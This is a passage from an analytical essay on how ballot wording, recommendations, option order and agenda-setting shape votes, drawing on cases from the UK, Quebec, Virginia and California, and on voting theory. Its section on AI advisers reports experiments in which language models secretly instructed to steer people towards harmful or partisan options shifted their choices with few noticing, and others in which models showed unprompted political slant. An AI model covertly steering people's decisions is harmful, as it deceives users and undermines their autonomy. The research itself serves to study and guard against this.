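The Electoral Commission (2015) reported that people found the proposed EU referendum question easy to understand, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "Yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission did not consider the question significantly leading. It was more concerned that people who wanted to leave would doubt the legitimacy of a vote to remain. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations to add "or leave the European Union" and to replace Yes and No with full descriptions of each choice.

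Interviews are a good way to find out that people misread a word or feel pushed towards an answer, and why, but they cannot measure a shift of a few points. If the researchers had split the 89 interviewees evenly between two wordings, the difference in support would have had a margin of error of about 21 points.

In 2015, the pollsters ICM and ComRes compared wordings on larger samples. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports that when the answers changed from Yes and No to something like Remain and Leave, the lead for staying in fell from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll and from 27 to 18 in ComRes's. Each person who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so support shifted by only about 4 points. Either result alone could be due to chance, but a real effect is more likely because the two agree.

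Leave won in 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%, a lead smaller than either change in the polls. This comparison does not prove that a Yes/No question would have kept the country in the EU, because the polls came before a year of intense campaigning. The wording also gave the two campaigns their names, so a different question would have led to a somewhat different debate.

The test also could not settle which kind of exit "Leave" meant. Renwick (2026) notes in *The Brexit effect on perceptions of referendums* that critics of the Brexit vote often demand that a proposal for change be spelled out in advance.

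Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty shows how a question's wording can be disputed when no neutral body tests it. The provincial government's question, 43 words long in English, asked whether voters agreed that Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership, and referred them to a bill and a dated agreement. Opponents said the mention of partnership hid the possibility of separation, while supporters saw the partnership as essential to the plan. The No side won with 50.6%. Canada's Parliament later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether any future question on secession is clear, which gives that power to the sovereignty side's main opponent.

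### Virginia's "restore fairness"

In 2026 Virginia's Democratic legislature asked voters to let it redraw the state's congressional districts before the next census. Democrats held six of the 11 districts, and the new map would have favoured them in 10. The ballot question said the change would "restore fairness" in the coming elections.

Republicans sued, arguing that the language was not neutral. A state judge blocked the measure partly because of its wording, but the state's Supreme Court let the vote go ahead, according to *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. On 21 April, 51.7% voted yes.

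Democrats presented the map as a response to President Trump's efforts to have Republican states redraw theirs. The speaker of the House of Delegates said people had voted yes to fight a "Trump power grab", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting plan*. Opponents looked at the balance within Virginia. In an opinion quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Virginia’s high court strikes down Democrats’ ‘10-1’ map*, a judge calculated that about 47% of the state's two-party voters would have had 9% of its seats under the new map. Whether the map was fair depended on which comparison a voter thought mattered, and the ballot question gave one side's answer.

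On 8 May the state's Supreme Court voided the result by four votes to three because of the amendment's timing, not its wording. Virginia requires an election for the House of Delegates between the legislature's first and second approval of an amendment. The legislature gave its first approval after early voting in that election had begun. The three dissenting judges thought an election meant only election day. The old districts stayed in place for 2026.

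A shift of 1.7 points would have reversed the vote, so even a small wording effect could have mattered. But the campaigns spent nearly $100 million on advertising, according to Shore Daily News' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Redistricting Referendum*. After that much advertising, many voters probably knew the arguments before they saw the question. We can't tell from the result alone how people would have voted on a neutral question.

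### California's voter ID title

Proposition 39 would have required Californians to show government-issued identification when voting in person, or to write four digits of an ID number on a postal ballot. While supporters collected signatures, its official title described it as establishing additional requirements for voter identification and citizenship verification. In July 2026 the office of Rob Bonta, the Democratic attorney general, replaced this with "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification."

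The measure's supporters, led by Republican Assemblyman Carl DeMaio, sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voter ID-backers sue California attorney general over ballot description* (2026), they argued that the title was not the "true and impartial" statement state law requires. They objected to its prohibitive tone and to the removal of any mention of citizenship checks. Bonta's office told CBS News that titles often change once a measure qualifies, and that all nine citizens' initiatives that year had changes (*California attorney general criticized for changing wording of voter ID ballot measure*).

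In August a judge ruled for Bonta, finding that the new language accurately described the measure. The judge rejected the argument from DeMaio's side that people without identification could still vote, though their votes would not count. Another judge tentatively found the supporters' own text for the voter guide misleading because it claimed that the measure would make voting easier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rejects challenge to California attorney general's description of voter ID measure* (2026).

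Bonta's title, unlike the earlier one, described what would happen to someone without identification. But it fitted in-person voting better than postal voting, which most Californians use. Postal voters would have had to write four digits rather than present a document, a detail that appeared only in the official summary below the title. A title can be a defensible description and still emphasise the part of a law that opponents most want people to notice.

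Courts rarely correct that kind of emphasis. In an earlier case about repealing a gas tax, a California judge ordered a new title, but an appeals court reversed the order because the attorney general has "considerable latitude" (KPBS, *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition*, 2026). Maryland's Supreme Court went further in September 2026, when it allowed a redistricting amendment to stay on the ballot but changed some of the wording (Rajaee, *Maryland Supreme Court allows redistricting question on November ballot*, 2026). The court ruled within hours of hearing the arguments (Wood, *Maryland Supreme Court puts redistricting question back on ballot*, 2026). Printing deadlines leave judges little time to test how voters would understand the wording.

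Proposition 39 failed, with 58.6% against it in early, incomplete returns. DeMaio partly blamed the title, but also a bad election for Republicans and advertisements linking the measure to Trump, according to KALW's *Voter ID ballot measure falls short* (2026). Polling suggests that the title was not the main cause, though it may have lost the measure some votes. In April, before the title changed, support fell from 56% to 39% when pollsters told voters who was for and against the measure, as Wolffe reported in the Sacramento Bee. In August, with the new title, support was 42%, according to Lucas (2026), in *California Bucks National Trend as Voter ID Initiative Faces Uphill Fight*. The April poll shows that partisan information alone could lower support that much.

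### Who should write the words

No author is free of interests, but the interests differ:

| Author | Example | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected attorney general | California | Has legal staff, and voters can remove an official who abuses the power | Belongs to a party and may oppose the measure |
| Legislature | Virginia | Knows what its proposal is meant to do | Has already voted for the proposal |
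| Board or nonpartisan official | Some US states | Has less to gain from either result | Answers less directly to voters, and someone has to appoint it |
| Independent commission | United Kingdom, where it advises Parliament | Can test wordings on voters and consult both sides | Needs time and money, and Parliament can ignore its advice |
| Proponents | Some US states | Know their own aims, and opponents cannot sabotage the title | Have every reason to advertise |

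People can dispute the wording of a ballot question even when unelected officials write it. Pennsylvania's Department of State, which is part of the governor's administration, wrote two questions about ending disaster emergencies for a May primary, and Republican officials complained of bias. Yost's *Ballot Initiative Experiment* describes a test of one official question against a plain-language version.

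California could give the job to its nonpartisan Legislative Analyst, who already writes descriptions for the voter guide. Republicans have proposed this without success. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KPBS that a legislative majority is much less likely to change a system that may benefit it.

When an AI generates the menu, the operator should not make the final decision on the question's wording, because it may want a particular option to win. An independent body could write the question from the final text of each option, and supporters and opponents could raise objections well before the printing deadline.

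### A split-sample test

That body can test whether two wordings produce different answers by giving each to a separate random group. The groups should be alike except for the question they see, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives* describes such a test of Pennsylvania's question on judges' retirement, which compared the May version, the November version and one in common language.

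Suppose that 1,000 people read "Should the law protect children by requiring labels on apps?" and another 1,000 read "Should the law require labels on apps?" Support is 54% in the first group and 49% in the second, a difference of 5 points. The 95% margin of error for that difference is

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/1,000 + 0.49 × 0.51/1,000) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 points. The difference is larger than the margin, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 people per wording.

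The test can't show which wording is fair. The phrase "protect children" may sway people with a claim that opponents dispute, or it may explain a purpose that the shorter question leaves unclear. The researchers can investigate by also asking both groups what a yes vote would do, for example whether an app without a label would become illegal. If both groups answer equally well, the extra words have increased support without improving people's understanding of what a yes vote would do.

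A third group could read the full proposal and arguments from both sides before answering. If 48% of that group supports the proposal, the shorter question gave a result closer to what informed voters would decide. This benchmark is only as reliable as the information the group receives, so each side should write its own arguments.

### Hundreds of wordings in an afternoon

Political campaigners were testing wording for advantage long before language models could write it. Truthout's *The Poll Democrats Need to Know About*, an opinion article by an advocate, promotes a 14-word California initiative to let the legislature decide budget and revenue matters by majority vote instead of two-thirds. The initiative led 73% to 22% in a poll of 800 likely voters. Its wording was clear, but it referred to "revenue" and did not mention that a lower threshold would make taxes easier to raise.

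An operator can have a language model write hundreds of versions of a question in an afternoon, then test them and keep the one that scores best. Scoring them by how many people understand the effect of a yes vote should produce a clearer question, but scoring them by how many people vote yes will favour phrases like "protect children" and "restore fairness". Each sentence in the winning version may be accurate, so a reviewer who sees only that version could miss that it was chosen to get more yes votes.

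Testing many wordings also produces false winners. If 200 wordings were equally persuasive and the operator tried each on 1,000 people, the best would still score about 4 points above average by luck. The operator has to test the leading wordings again on new people to find out whether they really differ.

Those first tests would need 200,000 answers, so an operator might instead ask a model to predict how people would respond. Errors about individuals, like GPT-4o's in the abortion trial, may partly cancel out across a large group, but not if the model's predictions about a particular phrase are consistently wrong in the same direction. The operator can use predictions to help discard confusing versions, but still needs real voters for the final comparison.

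The operator should state how it will score the wording before the model writes anything, and keep every version with its score. For a public vote, the score should measure how well people understand the question, with a separate check that supporters and opponents both accept the wording. If several versions are equally clear, the independent body should choose among them without seeing which one wins the most support.

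## Recommending, ranking and explaining options

A menu can favour one option even if it includes every option and words the question fairly. Suppose the committee's menu on children's apps lists blocking first, marks it "recommended" and gives it a page of explanation, while labels and no change get a sentence each. Aigul, Bolat and Dana can still vote as they like, but the position, the mark and the explanation may each increase support for blocking.

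### Three reasons to follow a mark

Most research on marked options concerns defaults, which take effect unless people choose something else, as a pre-ticked box does. These defaults are part of a form's design, unlike the legal fallback.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than comparing every option. People may also read it as advice from whoever designed the form. Or they may feel the option is already theirs, so switching seems like a loss.

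Each reason calls for a different remedy. If people are saving effort, the operator can make every option equally easy to select. That won't help when a ballot labels an option "recommended", because the label works mainly as an endorsement. Voters then need to know who is recommending the option and why. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. They also cite an experiment in which labelling a policy the status quo was enough to make it more attractive. An operator could exploit this preference for the status quo by describing blocking as a continuation of the current child-protection strategy.

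Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly the three reasons were likely to apply in each of 58 datasets on defaults. Defaults had larger effects where the design implied an endorsement or presented the option as the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Chile made refusing to be an organ donor take more effort when it began to require a notarised statement instead of a tick in a box.

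### How much of the effect is real

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined results from 73,675 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. For a choice between two options it is

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

where *p*₁ is the share who choose an option when it is the default and *p*₂ is the share who choose it when they have to opt in. If 40% would opt in, an effect of 0.68 means that 73% would keep the option as a default.

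Published averages like this can be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this with a method that uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate which studies are missing. It added eight studies with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that such studies may be missing because researchers don't bother to publish another demonstration of a well-known effect. But the method relies on results being spread symmetrically around one average, and these varied greatly. Ten of the 58 results were not statistically significant, and two went in the opposite direction.

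A 2022 dispute over nudges made such averages look less secure. Nudges, which include defaults, aim to influence choices without restricting them. The original analysis averaged 447 effects and got *d* = 0.43, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reduced the average to 0.04. Another team's correction gave −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). In the example, an effect of 0.04 would raise support from 40% to only 42%.

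Data Colada objected that an average of such different techniques means little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that the variation was important. PsyPost reports that their original letter had said some nudges might work even if the average nudge does not. The argument has continued in narrower fields. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change behaviour without financial incentives.

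The corrected averages cover all nudges, so they do not show that defaults have no effect. The 0.68 figure also does not predict the effect of a mark on a policy menu. An operator can measure that effect by showing the menu to two randomly assigned groups, one with the mark and one without.

The figure of 0.68 also compares a default for an option with a default against it, whereas a menu without a mark is neutral. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment with all three conditions. When organ donation was the default, 82% of people chose to donate, compared with 79% when they had to make an active choice and 42% when the default was not to donate. Almost the whole effect came from the default against donation. If a policy menu worked the same way, marking a popular reform would add little to its support, but marking the option of no change could reduce that support substantially.

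### What first place is worth

Evidence on order is better because California has in effect run an experiment in real elections. Since 1975, officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates for statewide office. They use that order in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts, and in each following district the name at the top moves to the bottom.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. They compared each candidate's share of the vote in first place with the same candidate's share in other positions. The gains below are in percentage points, and those in primaries for party candidates are shares of the party's vote:

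| Candidates | Gain in general elections | Gain in primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Smaller parties | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

For the two main parties in general elections, the results are too imprecise to rule out a gain of nearly one point. A different order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of primaries.

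Ho and Imai explain the pattern by suggesting that voters work down the list and stop when considering another candidate no longer seems worth the effort. A party label tells them a lot in a general election but doesn't help them choose in a primary, where every candidate has the same one. By this reasoning, the effect should be greater on long ballots and for little-known offices. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) also examines less prominent contests. It covers more than 29,000 local elections in California and reports that candidates listed first receive more votes.

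One much larger figure is probably wrong. Earlier researchers estimated that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last, and the Center for Civic Design (2025) still cites a ten-point gain in its advice on ballots. But the districts that listed Bush first already had more registered Republicans before the election. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions, the gain fell to about one point and could have been due to chance.

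A policy menu on an obscure subject, with no party positions attached, resembles a nonpartisan race more than a presidential one, although policies are not candidates. A gain of two points would be enough to reverse a close result. Among the 100 parents in the earlier example, labels beat blocking by 51 to 49, so blocking would win if two parents switched to it from labels.

### AI advisers with a hidden aim

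An AI system can also explain the options in conversation, where it can steer people without marking any option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people recruited online. Each person considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every decision had four fixed options in random order, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

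Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. For one group, GPT-4o acted as a neutral adviser. For a second, it had secret instructions to steer participants towards a particular harmful option. For a third, it had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics.

When the adviser had only the hidden aim, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61% of purchase decisions, compared with 28% with the neutral adviser. The abstract instead gives 62% and 36%. For personal problems, the shares were 42% and 13%. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. These shares include people who moved from one bad option to another, so they overstate how many gave up a good choice.

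Few participants mentioned noticing anything wrong. In purchase decisions, 13% of those with the plain hidden-aim adviser described signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose adviser had the tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers asked only for general impressions, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention. But in purchase decisions, 87% of those with the plain hidden-aim adviser called it helpful.

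### A mayor's budget

Unlike some purchases, policy choices often have no best answer that most people would accept. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

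The table shows how participants changed their own budgets, in percentage points, after talking to a model from the other side:

| Area | Democrats with a conservative model | Republicans with a liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All these changes except the last are statistically significant. They are smaller than the shifts Sabour and colleagues found, but five percentage points of a city's budget is a lot of money.

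When Fisher and colleagues asked directly, 54% of participants with a biased model recognised that it was biased. Recognising the bias did not detectably reduce its influence, although the sample was too small to rule out some protection. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less affected. A warning that an adviser may be biased is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

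The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one wrote about equality and vulnerable residents. A fact-checker could approve every sentence in both explanations and still miss the slant.

A model may also slant its explanations without being instructed to. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment about that year's presidential election with 935 registered US voters. Most of them discussed the two candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

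In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found two signs of slant. The models refused 36% of questions about the harms of Biden's policies but 17% of those about the harms of Trump's. They also wrote an average of 170 words about the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 about the benefits of Trump's. An operator could count refusals and words for each option on a menu, which would reveal crude imbalances but not differences in emphasis.

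### From participants to legislators

The participants in these experiments worked individually and briefly on a task, with one adviser. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in the experiments, and may steer people more effectively or refuse instructions to do so more often. Legislators work in different conditions, some of which protect them from being steered.

A legislator who follows the party line has less reason to care what a menu recommends. But a few people usually decide that line. If an AI adviser persuades the party's children's safety spokesperson, it may win the votes of dozens of members who never read the menu.

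Staff can check an adviser's claims, which participants in the experiments had little opportunity to do. That protection disappears if hurried staff ask the same model to summarise the menu. Opponents also help, because they gain from exposing a misleading explanation. The experiments had no opponents, and a legislature may have none on a technical bill that every party supports.

Real consequences should make legislators more careful than people making imaginary purchases. An assistant's influence could weaken or grow over time. Potter and colleagues note that the effects of political persuasion tend to fade and are weaker close to an election, but a legislator who consults the same assistant every day may receive the same slant many times.

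The experiments probably overstate the effect on a contested bill with clear party positions. They are a better guide to referendums on obscure subjects, where a single vote rarely matters and few people have reason to study the options. They may also apply to technical choices in committee, where one changed vote can decide the result.

### Comparing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to give no recommendation, but this leaves the explanations in place and does nothing about an adviser with a hidden aim. It also withholds useful knowledge from voters who know little themselves.

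Randomizing the order of options corrects only for the effects of order, and it works best when different voters see different orders. If each of three options comes first on a third of the ballots, they share the advantage of being first equally. A single random order for the whole electorate gives each option an equal chance of coming first, but the option drawn first still gets the entire advantage. An operator should also shuffle the options before asking a model to rank them. In Potter and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3 chose Trump in 15 of 100 runs, and his name came first in all 15.

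Advisers from opposed sides can expose each other's omissions. But two advisers are not enough for three options, because one who favours no change and one who favours blocking could both leave out labels, the compromise that would beat either of those options. Each option needs its own adviser. If the advisers are AI systems, they should not all depend on the same model and data.

Having each option's supporters explain it has a similar advantage, since they know the best case for it and want to make it. But they also have a motive to exaggerate, and well-funded groups can hire better writers. Equal word limits, a right of reply, independent fact-checking and drafting help for smaller groups would reduce these problems. For an important vote, the operator can combine supporters' explanations with random order, which takes little effort and doesn't deprive anyone of information.

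### When a recommendation is worth keeping

Suppose one of two flood defences will protect a town better, and residents only want the better one. A resident who studies the plans alone picks it 55% of the time, and a competent engineer picks it 80% of the time. If the engineer has a probability *s* of secretly steering people to the worse plan, the advice is right 0.8 × (1 − *s*) of the time. A resident does better by following the advice than by choosing alone as long as *s* is below about 31%.

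The case is less clear for a large group. If 101 residents vote independently, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time because many of their errors cancel out. If they all follow the engineer, the group is right at most 80% of the time. In a committee of three, independent voting raises accuracy only to 57%, so the members would do much better by following the engineer. Real voters share sources and are never fully independent, which strengthens the case for a recommendation.

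There is also evidence for AI advice on matters of preference. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party to each. They measured how well each party matched a voter on taxes, immigration and climate by

−Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on an issue, *z*ᵢ is the party's position and *w*ᵢ is how much the voter cares about the issue. A score of zero is a perfect match.

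For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that matched better than the one they had voted for, and for just over 10% it recommended a worse match. The gains were larger among people with little interest in politics or less formal education, who most need help. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The advice was simulated, so nobody acted on it, and three issues do not cover every reason to choose a party.

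Unlike a single mark for everyone, this kind of recommendation depends on the voter's priorities. In the earlier example, Bolat wants strictness at 5 and spending on lessons at 8. Current policy sets them at 5 and 2, and the package sets them at 3.5 and 4. If he cares equally about both issues, the formula gives current policy −6 and the package −5.5, so it recommends the package. If he cares five times as much about strictness, the scores are −6 and −11.5, so it recommends current policy.

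A menu can present advice this way and let readers inspect the formula and the positions. An engineer can say which flood wall will hold without deciding how much the town should spend on it. When an adviser recommends one option to everybody, the menu should name the adviser, disclose any interest the adviser has in the result, and list the priorities that would lead to a different choice.

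## Ordering the votes: how far a sequence can lead a majority

Once the options, their wording and any recommendations are ready, someone still has to decide the order of the votes. In the committee's majority cycle over children's apps, that order alone could make any of the three options win. When a policy covers several issues and the setter can keep adding proposals, a series of majority votes can end much further from what most people want.

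### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed that, if there is no Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, with each policy beating the one before it. The result applies when policies cover two or more issues and voters prefer whichever policy is nearer to their ideal point.

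The committee's two-issue example, which set strictness against spending on lessons, shows how such a chain works. Aigul's ideal is (2, 2), Bolat's is (5, 8), Dana's is (8, 2), and current policy is (5, 2). The committee votes three times:

| Vote | Proposal | Policy it replaces | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 3) | (5, 2) | Bolat and Dana |
| 2 | (1, 6) | (7, 3) | Aigul and Bolat |
| 3 | (9, 9) | (1, 6) | Bolat and Dana |

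The committee ends up at (9, 9), with very strict rules and very high spending. In a direct vote, this outcome would have lost to current policy by two to one. Current policy was 3 points from both Aigul's ideal and Dana's, and the new policy is 9.9 points from Aigul's and 7.1 from Dana's.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why there is always another step in the sequence. A line can be drawn across the map of policies so that no more than half the voters' ideal points lie on either side. Any point between a policy on one side of the line and its mirror image on the other beats that policy, because it is nearer to every voter whose ideal point is on the line or on its far side, and those voters are a majority.

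If all such lines cross at one point, that point cannot lose a majority vote, but real preferences almost never have the symmetry this requires. Without that symmetry, the setter can always use one of the lines to move the policy further from the centre. The setter can repeat this until the policy is so bad that a majority prefers the setter's real target.

The theorem's assumptions favor the setter, as Feld and colleagues point out. The setter knows everyone's preferences and can propose as many policies as they like, however different. Voters treat each vote as if it were the last and will switch to a policy that is only slightly better. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond distance-based preferences to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain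 can even reach a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and helped shape the agenda, which led to a fleet they liked.

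Because the result of one meeting could have been a coincidence, Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, also tested agendas on laboratory committees. They concluded from the results that the club's decision was not a coincidence.

Members in their study voted between sets of options, for example on whether to keep one group of fleets or another under consideration. Voting between sets gives the setter a power that votes between two single options do not. Suppose the 100 parents from the shortlist example must first choose between "a compromise", meaning labels, and "a clear-cut answer", meaning no change or blocking. If each parent votes for the set that contains their favourite, the clear-cut set wins by 89 to 11. This eliminates labels, even though they would have beaten either of the other options in a direct vote. Blocking then beats no change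 by 60 to 40.

If the parents instead vote against the set that contains the option they most dislike, all 100 choose labels. A setter therefore has to guess both what people want and how they choose between sets. Plott and Levine allow for this by modeling each member's decision rule as random.

*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) says that this research leaves little doubt that an agenda can be a major influence on a group's choice. But it considers the effect clearly established only where members can hardly talk to each other. In most legislatures members can talk, so someone might warn the others where the questions are leading.

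Members may tolerate a chair's self-serving ordering of votes even when they notice it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let chairs in a laboratory experiment choose the order of a known series of proposals. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour. Members traded votes in a way that favoured the early proposals, and they punished the chairs only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

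### Voters who look ahead

Far-sighted voters judge a proposal by where it will eventually lead. This limits a setter who has to announce all the proposals and their order before the first vote.

How far a sequence of votes can lead a majority depends on a relation called covering, which Nicholas Miller defined in 1980. Option *x* covers option *y* if *x* beats *y* in a two-way vote and every option that beats *x* also beats *y*. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, journal version 1984) that when voters are far-sighted, a fixed agenda cannot produce any option that the starting policy covers.

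If voters are far-sighted and the agenda is fixed, a setter can get any option that beats the starting policy, or that beats another option that does. With short-sighted voters, the setter can use a chain of any length, in which each option beats the one before it.

An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows the difference. Suppose Erlan chairs the committee and makes all the proposals but has no vote. There are four policies, and current policy is *z*:

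| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlan | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Aigul | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Bolat | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Dana | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

These rankings produce the following majority relation:

- *w* beats *x*.
- *x* beats *y*.
- *y* beats *z* and *w*.
- *z* beats *x*, and beats *w* by three votes to none.

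If the members are short-sighted, Erlan proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*. Each proposal beats the one before it, and he gets his favourite.

If they look ahead and Erlan has to fix the agenda, he cannot get *w*, because *z* covers it. The only policy that beats *z* is *y*, which also beats *w*. But *z* does not cover *x*, because *x* beats *y*. Erlan can get *x* by announcing that the committee will vote on *x* first and then set *y* against the winner. Aigul prefers *z* to *x*, but she can see that if *x* fails, *y* will beat *z* in the next vote. Since *y* is her last choice, she and Bolat vote for *x*, which then beats *y*.

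This is an upper limit on a setter's power. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) shows that the options no other option covers can include some that far-sighted voters would never choose under this kind of procedure.

### A setter who can adapt

Ali and colleagues then let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, but did not let the setter commit to later proposals. The number of votes is limited and known, and whichever policy wins the last vote becomes law.

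To find the result, one works backwards from the last vote. There, Erlan proposes whichever policy he likes best among those that beat the policy then in place. The table shows how each situation ends:

| Votes left | Policy in place: *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| 2 | *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| 3 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

With two votes left and *z* in place, Erlan proposes *y*. The final result after the last vote will be *x* if this proposal passes and *y* if it fails. Aigul and Bolat prefer *x* to *y*, so they vote yes.

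With three votes left, the committee proceeds like this:

1. Erlan proposes *y* against *z*. If it passes, two votes remain and the final result is *w*. If it fails, the final result is *x*. Aigul and Dana prefer *w* to *x*, so *y* passes.
2. He proposes *x* against *y*. Again, a yes leads to *w* and a no leads to *x*, so Aigul and Dana vote yes.
3. He proposes *w* against *x*. Aigul and Dana vote yes once more, and *w* becomes law.

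Erlan ends up with his favourite policy, although all three members prefer *z*, the policy they started with, to it. Aigul even began by voting for her last choice over her first, which was her best available vote.

The members cannot save *z* by informally agreeing to vote no each time, because at the last vote Bolat and Dana would both gain by breaking the agreement and accepting *y*. Aigul knows this, so she has no reason to keep it either.

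Ali and colleagues call a set of preferences manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Given enough votes, the setter can get their favourite from any starting policy if and only if this condition holds. When it holds and there are n options, n − 1 votes are always enough.

Where the condition fails, being able to adapt can hurt the setter. Suppose Aigul, Bolat and Dana now all rank *x* first. Aigul ranks the rest *w*, *y*, *z*, Bolat ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, and Dana ranks them *z*, *w*, *y*. If Erlan can adapt, the result is *x*, because the members know he would propose it at the last vote as the best he could get. But if he can bind himself to an agenda of *w* and then *y*, the members never vote on *x*. They accept *w* at the first vote because refusing it would lead to *y*, which Aigul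 and Dana like less. Fixing the order in advance therefore protects voters only if the setter cannot also leave out the option they want.

### More issues and side payments

Whether preferences are manipulable depends largely on how many issues the committee decides at once. On a single issue, a majority will not accept a move towards the setter's ideal from the median voter's ideal or from any policy between the two. With two issues, preferences are not manipulable if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With three or more issues and preferences based on distance, Ali and colleagues prove that preferences are almost always manipulable. A setter with extreme views can then get their way even if the voters nearly agree.

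This is because a small sideways move takes policy only slightly farther from the setter's ideal. Suppose the ideal is 10 points from current policy. Moving the policy 1 point sideways puts it 10.05 points away. If the setter then moves it 0.1 points closer, the distance is 9.95, which is a gain. So the setter needs a sideways move that a majority likes enough to also accept a small move toward the setter's ideal.

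With two issues, the setter can move policy sideways only to the left or right along a line. If current policy is at the median position on that line, neither direction has a majority. With three issues, the setter can move sideways in any direction on a plane, and some direction almost always has majority support, for the same reason that there is rarely a Condorcet winner among two-issue policies.

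A setter who wants something extreme on one or two issues can therefore gain by adding a third, even one on which current policy already suits the setter perfectly. The added issue gives the setter more small concessions to trade. Unlike the added issues in Riker's cases, it need not divide an existing majority by itself.

Money has the same effect. If a proposal can move money between voters, the setter can always take something from one person and give a little to everyone else. Suppose the committee divides a grant of 9, with 3 for each member and nothing for Erlan, and he can make three proposals:

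| Stage | Aigul | Bolat | Dana | Erlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
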